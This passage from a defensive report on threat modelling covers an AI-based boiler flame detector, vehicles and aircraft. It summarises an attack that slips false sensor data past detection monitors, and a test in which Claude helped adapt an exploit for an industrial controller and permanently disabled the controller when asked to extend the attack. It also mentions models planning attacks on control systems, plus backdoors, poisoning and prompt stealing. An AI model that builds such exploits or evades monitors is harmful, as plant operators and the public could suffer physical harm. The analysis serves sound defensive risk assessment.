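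The ratings have two other weaknesses. First, one success is enough to earn a rating, and the definitions don't lower it when later tests fail. Hiding a stop sign from a commercial car would count as demonstrated because of the 2 combinations that worked, regardless of the results in the other 28. Second, a technique gets the same rating whatever the target. Attackers may have used a technique many times against chatbots without anyone knowing whether it works on a flame camera.

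A sensible rule is to require less evidence for attacks that could do more harm. If a wrong output could kill someone, a sound argument should be enough to list the attack. If the attack could only waste fuel, the engineer can wait for a demonstration before listing it. The engineer can then use the maturity rating to help decide which entries to test first.

### What attackers did and what companies feared

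In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues described phishing attackers who cropped and blurred images instead of optimising them. They argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams had therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial machine learning. They wanted threat models to include the attacker's costs.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become targets. Many companies, then, waited for some sign of danger before they acted. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and compared their use of AI with the six most studied attacks. All six were applicable in practice,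 but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information that real attackers seldom have.

These studies describe conditions before 2025, when attackers had much weaker AI tools. They support keeping the well-known attack classes on the list and asking, for each one, what the attacker would have to find out. The answer affects the feasibility rating because the vehicle standard's scoring method gives a system up to 11 points for keeping its design secret.

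### Points for keeping the design secret

Those points count for little if an attacker does not need the secret. Engineers have long known that someone with a full mathematical model of a vehicle could feed it false data without triggering its monitors. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates an attacker who has no such model. This attacker can read the messages on a car's internal network and change one of them, the car's reported position in its lane. The attacker learns how that signal usually behaves from recordings of normal driving, then sends false positions that fit the pattern. The lane-keeping system corrects an error that does not exist and steers the car out of its lane.

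The car ended up about 1.25 metres off course, in a lane with only 0.9 metres on either side of the centre. It stayed outside the lane for 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack. The seven monitors, five of which used machine learning, were set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal readings. None raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of readings during the attack. An attacker with full design data did no better:

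| Factor | With the design data | With recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **8** |
| **Feasibility** | **Low** | **High** |
| **Risk** | **3** | **5** |

The secret accounts for only 7 of the 13 points, and removing those 7 alone would leave 14, which is medium. The rating reaches high because learning from recordings is also quicker and takes less skill than working with the design data.

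The score of 8 may be too low for many cars, because it assumes that the attacker can already change messages on the network. If gaining that access took an expert a month, the total would be 14, which is still one level above the rating for the attacker with the design data. The test simulated a 380-kilogram electric vehicle at 20 kilometres per hour, with results averaged over three runs, so it is better evidence about whether the attacker needs secrets than about the danger to a family car.

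The boiler is vulnerable in the same way. An intruder who records its temperature, pressure and fuel settings for a few weeks could learn how they change together without seeing an engineering drawing. In the simulation, the false positions also got past monitors that compared them with the car's other signals, so comparing the boiler's temperature with its pressure may offer less protection than it seems.

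Attackers have other ways to learn about a plant. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* summarises a review by Dragos, which found that several state-aligned groups began mapping control loops in 2025. They copied configuration and alarm files and identified the workstations that engineers use to program equipment. The security company Kaspersky predicts that the industrial problems companies type into public AI models will eventually help attackers, according to Help Net Security. The engineer should give points for secrecy only after asking what an intruder could learn by watching the boiler or copying its files.

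### Should a detector lower the rating?

In the vehicle study, four cruder attacks also received the maximum risk of 5, although the monitors detected them easily. To separate them from the stealthy attack, ud din and Ahmed propose adding a factor for detection:

**R = 1 + I × F × E**

I is the impact value, F is the feasibility value, and E is the share of attacked readings that the best monitor fails to flag. The risk from the stealthy attack barely changes, from 5 to 4.91. The risk from repeating old readings falls from 5 to 1.83, and the risk from sending random values falls to 1.01.

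The proposal is reasonable if an alarm leads to a safe response in time. But a monitor that only writes to a log doesn't keep a car in its lane, and the crude attacks pushed the simulated car much further off course, by as much as 64 metres. E is also a poor measure of whether anyone would notice the attack. A monitor that flags two-thirds of the readings has almost certainly revealed it, yet the formula still keeps a third of the original product. For the boiler, the engineer should lower the rating only if the alarm closes the fuel valve before unburned fuel reaches a dangerous level.

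### AI models against industrial controllers

Feasibility ratings also depend on the time and skill an attacker needs, and AI models can reduce both. In a 2026 test by the security company Forescout, researchers used Claude to adapt a known attack on one industrial controller to work on a similar one. The attack let them run their own code on the device. The main session took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74.

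The researchers had to help a lot, supplying technical context and steering Claude away from false leads. They acknowledge that an expert working alone might have done the job faster and more cheaply. When they asked Claude to extend the attack, it permanently disabled the controller. But once the hardest problem was solved, Claude wrote two working variations in 12 minutes. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models, so the result probably understates what an attacker could do now.

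The test changed Forescout's advice. In earlier research, Forescout had used the original flaw in a scenario where an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge, and said such attacks "should likely not be near the top of your priority list". It now recommends that owners stop dismissing flaws that seem hard to exploit.

Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos, another security company, gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%, and the best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, and nobody carried out the plans. Because the models were given the information they needed, the results are only weak evidence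 that AI can replace secret knowledge of a plant.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One of its two scenarios was a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Across the tests, multiplying the computing power available to a model by a given factor improved performance by a similar amount each time, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore use money to make up for some missing skill, but the five feasibility factors have no obvious place for a computing budget.

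Real attackers have started to use AI-written scripts. In August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using them against a widely used family of industrial controllers, including versions built for safety systems. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". They judge that the attackers are mostly gathering information and preparing. The weaknesses involved are already known.

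Recent attacks have had real but limited physical effects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers who targeted water utilities in 12 US states changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods. The article does not attribute the attacks to AI.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, describes AI-enabled threats to industrial systems as "no longer hypothetical", and the August warning supports that. But these attacks are carried out with AI, and none targets a plant's own model.

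### Rescoring the forged flame picture

The original score for an intruder forging the flame camera's images over the network was based on an expert who needed a month and had confidential knowledge of the control network. The second column below covers the case where an AI tool lets a proficient attacker do the work in a week. In the third, the attacker can also learn most of the network's layout after breaking in, so the knowledge counts as restricted instead of confidential.

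| Factor | Original | Less time and skill | Less secrecy too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **15** | **11** |
| **Feasibility** | **Low** | **Medium** | **High** |
| **Risk** | **3** | **4** | **5** |

The impact is the same in every column, so a ten-point drop in the attacker's effort is enough to raise the risk from the middle of the scale to the top.

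The second column is plausible for this attack because much of the attack is ordinary intrusion, where the agencies and Dragos have seen AI save time. The column would be harder to defend for an attack that needs new code for an unfamiliar controller, since Forescout's test still required an expert. An engineer should therefore rescore each attack separately rather than subtract the same number of points from all of them.

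The change may also leave the overall rating unchanged. The attack in which the contractor places an object in front of the camera was already rated medium, and the standard's example rates each threat by its easiest attack path. If AI helps only the network intruder, the threat stays at 4 in the second column and rises to 5 in the third.

AI seems to affect the window of opportunity less than any other factor, although a faster attacker can do more in a short time. If the factory removed the permanent connection into the control network, the window might change from moderate (4 points) to difficult (10 points), which would raise the total in the third column to 17, or medium. The owner has more control over that connection than over how skilled attackers become.

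### Faster attacks or new ones

Many industrial security specialists say that AI speeds up old attacks and does not create new ones. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) lists five familiar activities that AI makes easier, but does not test the claim: gathering information, deceiving staff, linking weaknesses, avoiding detection and learning how the defender reacts. Dragos reaches a similar conclusion from the intrusion at the Mexican water utility, where its investigators examined more than 350 files, most of them scripts written by AI, and found no new industrial capability. The speed stood out, because Claude recognised the gateway to the control systems within hours, for an attacker who had shown no real knowledge of such systems.

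The largest set of cases comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions, all of which fitted a category in ATT&CK. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 54 accounts used AI to move from one system to another inside a victim's network.

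The perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers described each action by choosing from ATT&CK's categories. Those categories also cannot express an important difference between attackers. The attacker with the highest risk score used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used, but had an AI agent carry out many stages of the attack and decide what to do next.

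For the boiler, the reply is mostly right. The engineer doesn't need a separate entry for a flame picture forged with AI, because the controller responds to the picture the same way whoever made it. But the existing entry needs a new feasibility score.

Some combinations of attacks may have become easier to carry out. Forging the flame picture and disabling the ultraviolet detector at the same time used to require a person or team who understood cameras, networks and safety equipment. An AI agent that can carry out several stages by itself might let one moderately skilled person attempt both. Nobody has reported this at a plant, but an engineer who rated this combination as very difficult because it needed several experts should score it again.

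## How much each method finds and misses

An engineer can score only the attacks that are already on the list. Researchers judge the list itself by three measures:

- Recall: the share of the real threats that the list contains.
- Precision: the share of the listed threats that are real.
- Agreement: how much the lists that different people make for the same system overlap.

Suppose the boiler faces 40 real threats, and an engineer lists 25, of which 20 are real. Precision is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and recall is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If a colleague also finds 20 real threats, and 10 of them are on both lists, the two agree on 10 of the 30 real threats found between them, or 33%.

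Recall matters more than precision for a boiler, because a false entry wastes an afternoon while a missing one can leave the fuel valve undefended. Recall is also harder to measure, because nobody has the complete list of 40 threats. Researchers use a reference list instead, so a method isn't marked down for missing a threat that the list also lacks. Figures for automated tools often don't measure recall. For example, the 63% of SAMD's vulnerabilities that its developers confirmed is a measure of precision, and DefenseWeaver's 11 confirmed attack paths have no total to compare against.

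Precision also depends on how we define a real threat. If only attacks that MITRE rates as "realised" counted, most entries on the boiler's list would be false positives.

### Overlooking threats in the catalogue

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured the precision and recall of STRIDE. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had lectures on the method, about 50 pages of documentation, and Microsoft's catalogue of threats. Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then marked each team's report.

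The average team worked for 25 hours, found 21 correct threats, overlooked 39 and reported 5 incorrect ones. Precision averaged 81% and recall 36%. In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version with login and access controls. They took almost three times as long, but their precision and recall were lower, at 76% and 31%.

The overlooked threats were all in the catalogue the students used, so a good catalogue does not guarantee a good list. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting and suspected that the number of threats overwhelmed them. Teams missed more denial-of-service threats than any other type, almost three times as many as they correctly identified. That would be a serious weakness on the boiler, where a blocked shut-off command is one of the worst threats.

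The teams' results also varied widely. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, and another found 8 of 60. The time teams spent did not explain how many threats they found. Most students thought the method was easy or of normal difficulty, and apparently did not realise how much they had missed.

These recall figures may not carry over to an AI component. The experts accepted a threat as correct only if they could relate it to the catalogue, which covered ordinary software. If a team had listed an object in front of a flame camera as a threat, the experts might have marked it incorrect.

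STRIDE still seemed to help. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using it. Beforehand, every team assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they asked for secure channels for passwords and time limits on sessions. There were only four teams and no comparison group, but the result suggests that even an incomplete list of threats can improve a design.

### Comparing one method with another

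STRIDE has two main versions. In the per-element version, analysts examine each part of the diagram separately, and in the per-interaction version they examine pairs of parts that communicate. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* tested both in a 2018 experiment. According to Mbaka and Tuma's *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), the experiment involved 110 students and found a significant difference between the versions in recall, but not in precision or correct threats per hour.

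Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students, who analysed a home monitoring system, mostly in pairs. They measured precision but not recall. The per-interaction teams had slightly higher precision, whereas the per-element teams had scored slightly higher in 2018, but neither difference was significant. A further statistical test did not show that the two versions performed equally well, so it remains unclear whether they differ.

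Either version could miss the boiler's most awkward combination, in which a false flame report and an accurate thermometer together keep fuel flowing. The camera and the thermometer send data to the controller but not to each other, so they would not come up as a pair.

Other comparisons are just as inconclusive. Mbaka and Tuma cite an experiment in which people found threats more effectively with a visual method than with a textual one, and a repeat in which the two methods worked equally well. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) mentions earlier trials in which people performed better with attack trees. None of these trials compares the four starting points.

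*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compares two teams of vehicle-industry professionals who analysed the same system for updating a truck's software from a phone. Three people used ordinary STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end. Four used eSTRIDE, in which the team first decides which assets matter most and follows those through the system. Each team had up to six hours.

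| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **Correct threats** | **12** | **13** | **6** |
| Entries with too little detail to judge | 15 | 0 | |

The eSTRIDE team found twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team, including all four that the STRIDE team found. In Tuma and colleagues' longer version of the study, with 15 participants at two companies, those using eSTRIDE again found twice as many high-priority threats and about the same number of threats overall. This supports considering harm early, although the teams were so small that personalities may explain some of the difference.

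Precision also depends heavily on how the threats are marked. Tuma and colleagues left the 15 vague entries out of the calculation, which gave the STRIDE team a precision of 100%. Counting them as wrong would give 44%. Mbaka and Tuma counted threats without a description as wrong, which partly explains why their students averaged only 40% and 43%.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The two truck teams found 19 different threats between them and agreed on only 6, or 32%. The size of the overlap gives a rough estimate of the total, by a method that biologists use to count animals from two catches:

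**total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (12 × 13) ÷ 6 = 26**

The eSTRIDE team found half of the threats that the STRIDE team found, so it probably found about half of all the threats. On this estimate, both teams missed about seven threats.

That holds only if the teams worked independently and every threat was equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher. For high-priority threats alone, the formula gives (4 × 8) ÷ 4 = 8, which would mean that the two teams together found them all. The numbers are too small to trust that result.

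### A trial on an AI system

Fewer trials involve AI systems. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-specific methods to a company's email and reporting system, and all three methods started from the system's parts. Nine of the ten OWASP risk categories for language models applied to the system. One method covered three of the nine, and the other two covered the same three plus prompt injection. None covered the other five: supply-chain weaknesses, unchecked output, excessive power to act, leaks of the model's standing instructions, and misinformation.

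Using all three methods together would therefore have covered four categories, no more than either of the two better methods alone, because methods with the same starting point can miss the same categories.

This is the coverage of threat categories, not the share of all threats found, because finding one threat was enough to cover a category. The researchers applied the methods themselves, and seven of the company's developers rated the results based on a report. The developers gave every method its lowest score for threats involving people's behaviour, which matters for a boiler with an operator.

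### Why longer lists are not necessarily better

The length of a threat list is a poor measure of its quality. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, worked with a water-treatment testbed for which engineers had designed 36 attacks by hand. Software then generated 117,960 attack patterns from the plant data recorded during those attacks.

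Umer and colleagues tried some of the patterns on the testbed. Of the first 15, three matched what the plant was already doing and one had no visible effect. The other 11 disturbed the process, but three of those had much the same effect because they kept raising the water level in one tank. A team could list those three as separate attacks or as variants of one attack that overfills the tank.

The boiler's list has the same problem. "Fuel flows into a dark furnace" could be one entry, or hundreds if the engineer wrote one for each combination of temperature, pressure and valve position. A fair comparison should therefore count the different dangerous commands each method finds and the different ways of causing them.

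### Gaps in ATLAS

Some researchers have looked for omissions by comparing one published list with another. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) collected 89 attack scenarios. Only 15 came from ATLAS, while 60 came from the AI Incident Database and most of the rest from research papers. They used the other sources to propose additions to ATLAS. Convolutional neural networks, which are often used to classify images, were among the most common targets. The boiler's flame model could well be a network of this type.

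*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with a language-model system that extracted threats from more than 300 articles. Of its 93 threats, 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The two studies used such different mixes of sources that comparing them cannot show whether ATLAS became more complete between them.

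Foundjem and colleagues report that ATLAS lacked several attacks, including stealing commercial language models through their programming interfaces and extracting memorised training data. But six months earlier, *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, had matched model theft and data leakage to existing ATLAS techniques. The disagreement is probably about detail, because ATLAS can include a general technique without describing each variation.

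The Japanese guide found no ATLAS entry for five attacks:

| Attack | What it does | Relevance to the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Reveals a hidden detail of a training record | Commercial secrets |
| Property inference | Reveals a general fact about the training data | Commercial secrets |
| Prompt stealing | Recovers the instructions given to a generative model | Only if the factory adds a language model |
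| Adversarial fine-tuning | Retrains a model to remove its restrictions | Only if the factory adds a language model |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits in a computer's memory | Could alter the model while it runs |

Rowhammer is the most important of these for safety. It could change the model's parameters in memory without altering the stored model file, so checking the file would not reveal the change. Whether the attack would work depends on the controller's memory and on whether an attacker can run software on the controller.

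These gaps were in the mid-2025 version of ATLAS. MITRE added roughly 60 techniques and sub-techniques between September 2025 and May 2026, so the engineer should search the current release before recording any of the five as missing.

Comparisons like this can show that a list is missing a threat, but not what share of all threats it is missing. Some threats will also be missing from every source, such as attacks that their victims keep secret.

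### The four boiler lists side by side

The table compares some of the threats from the boiler's four lists. "Past attacks" combines the industrial matrix with ATLAS, and "accidents" combines STPA-Sec with CCE.

| Threat to the boiler | Past attacks | Attack classes | Parts | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object in view passes for a flame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder forges the flame picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
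| Altered records teach the next model something wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone copies the model or its data to rehearse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone stops the pressure cut-off from working | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder silences the alarms | Yes | No | No | No |
| A certain lamp triggers a backdoor planted through the camera | No | Yes | No | No |
| The operator's switch to manual control does not reach the controller | No | No | Yes | No |
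| Someone deletes the record of a changed pressure limit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shifted timings teach the model to add fuel before air | No | No | No | Yes |
| A false flame report and an accurate low temperature keep fuel flowing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Corrupted memory changes the model while it runs | No | No | No | No |
| Repeated false shutdowns lead someone to bypass the flame detector | No | No | No | No |

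This example illustrates the methods but does not test them. The boiler is invented, nobody drew up the lists independently, and the selection favours threats that some methods find and others miss. Recall calculated from the table would range from 38% to 54%, but those figures would not show how much each method finds in practice.

"No" means that the threat is missing from that boiler list, though the method might still find it. For example, ATLAS includes backdoors, and an analyst using STPA-Sec could find the blocked switch by examining the operator's commands as carefully as the controller's.

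The two threats in the last rows came from elsewhere. The memory attack is in the Japanese guide, and the bypassed detector came from thinking about how people react to a week of false alarms. The table may also be missing threats that nobody has thought of.

### Is it worth combining methods?

Combining methods helps a lot if they miss threats independently of each other. If each method also had the 36% recall of the students' STRIDE lists, two would find 59% of the threats and four would find 83%. But if every method misses the same threats, extra methods add nothing, which is close to what happened with the three AI-specific methods. An engineer should therefore combine methods with different starting points, such as accidents and attack classes, before adding a second method that starts from the parts.

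In the truck study, combining the two teams' lists produced a real gain, because either team alone would have missed six or seven of the 19 threats. Adding the eSTRIDE team's list to the STRIDE team's doubled the number of high-priority threats, but the STRIDE team's list added only medium- and low-priority threats to the eSTRIDE team's. Some of the gain may have come from having more people, since two teams using the same method might also have found different threats. A fair test would need several professional teams for each method.

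The effort is easier to estimate. Four analyses would take 100 hours at the students' average of 25 hours each, and almost 300 at the third-year average of 74. The engineer then has to merge the results. The boiler table has 25 "yes" cells for only 11 different threats, so 14 entries are duplicates, and they would appear under different names. For example, the object in front of the camera is "Evade AI Model" in ATLAS, "evasion" in the NIST taxonomy and "spoofing" in STRIDE.

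Even a single list can contain duplicates. *Securing AI Systems* notes that NIST lists model poisoning under three numbers, depending on the attacker's goal and the type of system. The engineer can merge two entries if the same defence would stop both. The object and the forged picture should stay separate, because signing the camera's pictures would expose the forgery but not the object.

An engineer can save time by starting with the accidents, identifying the dangerous commands, and then examining only the parts that can influence those commands. The engineer can use the attack classes and MITRE's matrices afterwards as checklists. The eSTRIDE results give this order some support, but the eSTRIDE team's shortcuts made it skip one medium-priority and two low-priority threats that the STRIDE team found. An engineer rushing through the boiler analysis could skip the deleted record in the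 same way.

For commands that can kill someone, it is worth having a second person list the threats without seeing the first list. The duplicates are intentional, because the overlap shows roughly how many threats are still missing. If the second list adds only minor threats, the engineer has a reason to stop, but if it adds a serious one, such as a new way to fill an unlit furnace with fuel, a third list is probably worth the time.

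## Which attacks certification puts in scope

So far the engineer has decided when the threat list is long enough. If the product needs approval, an authority also decides, and it starts by defining which equipment it will examine and which kinds of attack count. A threat outside this scope may be just as dangerous, but the authority is unlikely to refuse approval because of it.

Inside the scope, the authority wants a trace from each threat to a defence and from each defence to a test. For one of the boiler's threats, the trace could look like this:

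| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Threat | After the burner goes out, an object in front of the camera passes for a flame |
| Hazard | The furnace contains unburned fuel (H-2) |
| Defence | An ultraviolet flame detector cuts the power to the fuel valve by itself |
| Test | With the fuel line closed by hand further up, testers hold a picture of a flame in front of the camera and time how long the detector takes to shut the valve |
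| Pass mark | The valve shuts before a real fuel flow would have become dangerous |

A reviewer can see an empty cell at once. Earlier methods could leave the engineer with good lists of threats and defences without anyone checking that they matched.

Authorities also demand more where an attack's consequences are worse. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes in its guidance, *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), that an attack with a "major" effect on safety may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. Applicants don't have to follow this guidance, but they need EASA's agreement to use another approach.

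### Why a failure rate does not fit an attacker

Authorities expect designers of large aeroplanes to show that a failure capable of destroying the aircraft will happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that long, so designers combine the known failure rates of parts. Suppose a landing system relies on two sensors, and each gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If they fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the target.

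The calculation doesn't work for an attack. An attacker breaks the assumption of independence and will choose to strike during a landing in fog rather than at a random hour of the flight. A method that works on one aircraft will probably work on others of the same type.

The rate of attacks also depends on people, whom the designer cannot test. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 30 million hours in ten years. A single successful attack in the tenth year would bring the rate to one per 30 million flight hours, about 33 times the target, without any change in the design.

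Industrial plants have the same problem. The process-safety standard IEC 61511 grades a safety function by how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. A function at the second of the standard's four levels should fail no more than once in 100 demands. This rate reasonably describes a relay that sometimes sticks, but a cut-off that an intruder has reprogrammed can fail every time.

*Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), a standard from the US aviation body RTCA, says existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption". Security standards therefore usually replace failure rates with a judgement of how difficult an attack is. EASA's guidance combines that difficulty with the severity of the result, much as the vehicle industry's TARA does with its feasibility points. This judgement is less precise than a failure rate, but it is used because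 any precise rate for attacks would be made up.

### The attacks in the vehicle rules

The vehicle industry has the most explicit official list. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, contains the cybersecurity rules that many countries apply before they approve a new type of vehicle. Part A of its Annex 5 lists threats in seven groups:

| Group | Sub-groups | Numbered examples |
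|---|---|---|
| Back-end servers (the manufacturer's or a supplier's computers that serve vehicles on the road) | 3 | 9 |
| Communication channels | 8 | 20 |
| Update procedures | 2 | 5 |
| Unintended human actions that help an attacker | 1 | 2 |
| External connections | 3 | 7 |
| Vehicle data and code | 7 | 14 |
| Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without enough protection | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | **30** | **67** |

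Summaries that count 69 examples are probably splitting the last entry, 32.1, which contains three.

An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered the risks from every threat listed in Part A. The manufacturer must also put proportionate defences in place and test them before approval. The authority or its technical service then tests a sample on a real vehicle, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. An attack the manufacturer underrates is therefore less likely to get an independent test.

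None of the 67 examples mentions AI, training data or an altered road sign. Some of them still cover part of an attack on a model:

| Attack on the vehicle's AI | Nearest entries in Annex 5 | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone poisons the training data | 1.1 and 1.2: an insider or intruder misuses a back-end server to attack vehicles | Partly. They cover the break-in, but not false data that the vehicles themselves collect on the road |
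| A supplier delivers a model with a backdoor | 27.1: hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack" | Well, if the team counts a model as software |
| An attacker sends a false model update | 12.1, 12.2 and 12.4: forged updates or stolen signing keys | Well |
| A poisoned model arrives as a genuine update | 12.3: someone manipulates the software before a sound update process | Well, but the listed defence does not |
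| Another car sends false data | 4.1 and 11.2: forged or malicious messages | Well |
| Someone alters a road sign | 6.1, 16.3 and 32.1: untrusted information, interference with sensors, and manipulation of what a sensor collects | Poorly |

Entry 12.3 is close to the attack in which the boiler's supplier trains a model on altered records and delivers the model through the proper channel. The mitigation in Annex 5 is secure update procedures. A poisoned model would pass these, because they would confirm that it came from the supplier and wasn't changed in transit. The manufacturer would also have to check the training data or test the model under conditions an attacker might have targeted.

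Each of the three entries covers the road sign only if read broadly. Entry 6.1 is in the group on communication channels, and its listed defence is to verify that messages are authentic, but a painted sign has no digital signature. Entry 16.3 covers "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", where "sensors" may refer only to wireless ones. Its defence is to secure systems that have remote access, which would not protect a camera.

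Entry 32.1 is the closest match to a patch on a stop sign. Its example is a magnet that misleads a working sensor on the gearbox, much as the patch misleads a working camera. But the entry comes under physical manipulation of systems, which suggests tampering with the vehicle, and the person who places the patch never goes near the vehicle.

A manufacturer can't ignore the altered sign, because UNECE also requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers interactions with external systems and "any other relevant risk". If a listed defence is irrelevant or too weak, the manufacturer has to find another. The annex lists comparing data from different sources as a defence against manipulated sensor data, and a car could do this by checking a sign against its map. The broader requirement is hard to enforce because a reviewer can tick off the 67 numbered examples, but will notice that the altered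 sign is missing only if they think of it themselves.

### One road sign and four standards

The regulation doesn't tell manufacturers how to do the assessment. UNECE expects authorities to have staff who understand automotive risk assessment, and gives three standards as examples: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434. A fourth, ISO/PAS 8800, came out in December 2024 and deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. They divide the causes of an accident between them, so which one applies to a misread stop sign depends on why the car misread it:

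| Why the car misreads the sign | Standard | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the electronics corrupts the picture | ISO 26262, on faults | Detects the fault and moves to a safe state |
| Snow or low sun hides the sign, and everything works as designed | ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality | Finds the conditions that cause the error, and improves or restricts the function |
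| The training images included too few signs of this kind | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 | Corrects the data and checks the model again |
| Someone puts a patch on the sign to deceive the car | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity | Rates the threat in a TARA and decides on a defence |

This division makes sense for most causes because each needs different expertise. The patch is harder to assign. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by the driver but leaves attacks to the security standard. A security team using that standard usually starts with the assets inside the vehicle, but a stop sign is outside it and belongs to the local council. The safety and security teams could therefore each reasonably assume that the other has dealt with the patch.

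If the car drives through the junction, its response is the same in all four rows. A manufacturer could keep one entry for "the car does not stop at a stop sign", list the causes beneath it, and name a person responsible for each cause. The team working on ISO 21448 probably already photographs dirty and half-hidden signs, so it could add patched ones at little extra cost. The security specialists would advise on which patches to try. Published attacks transferred poorly to commercial cars, so the specialists should design some for the car's own cameras and memory.

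ISO/PAS 8800 makes the boundary harder to draw, because the same weakness can make a model vulnerable to both unusual weather and deliberate patterns. More varied training data may help with both. Unlike weather, though, an attacker may be able to search for the remaining errors, so the security team still has to assess that possibility.

### Electronic attacks on aircraft

Aviation's security standards define a type of attack instead of listing examples. The standards come in three pairs, each with an American number (DO) and a European number (ED). DO-326A/ED-202A describes the process, DO-356A/ED-203A describes the methods, and DO-355/ED-204 covers the work after the aircraft enters service. EASA accepts all three pairs as a way to show compliance.

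EASA describes an assessment that starts with the aircraft's security environment and assets, then covers the attack paths and finally the effect on safety. The applicant judges whether the existing protection is enough, and if not, adds defences and repeats the assessment until the remaining risks are acceptable. The applicant checks each defence with a combination of analysis, inspection and robustness tests. EASA asks for tests from an attacker's point of view only "when necessary".

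All this applies to "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" (IUEI). RTCA defines it as a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft through human action, resulting from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction of information or aircraft system interfaces. The definition includes malware, forged data and the effects of external systems, but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance.

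The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) uses almost the same definition. This proposed rule would require makers of large aeroplanes, engines and propellers to identify, assess and mitigate the risks from IUEI. So far, the FAA has imposed such requirements one project at a time through "special conditions", starting with the Boeing 787. It had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office by 1 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). On the same day, it published special conditions for a Boeing 757-200 that Honeywell was modifying to connect to outside networks (FAA, 2026).

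### Would a painted runway marking count?

Cameras may soon help to land aircraft. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, includes visual landing among the practical uses of AI in aviation. Suppose someone paints a marking on or near a runway, and it makes such a system misjudge where the runway begins. The definition of IUEI doesn't clearly settle whether this counts:

| Part of the definition | The painted marking |
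|---|---|
| Human action | Yes |
| Could affect the aircraft | Yes, if the aircraft steers by the camera |
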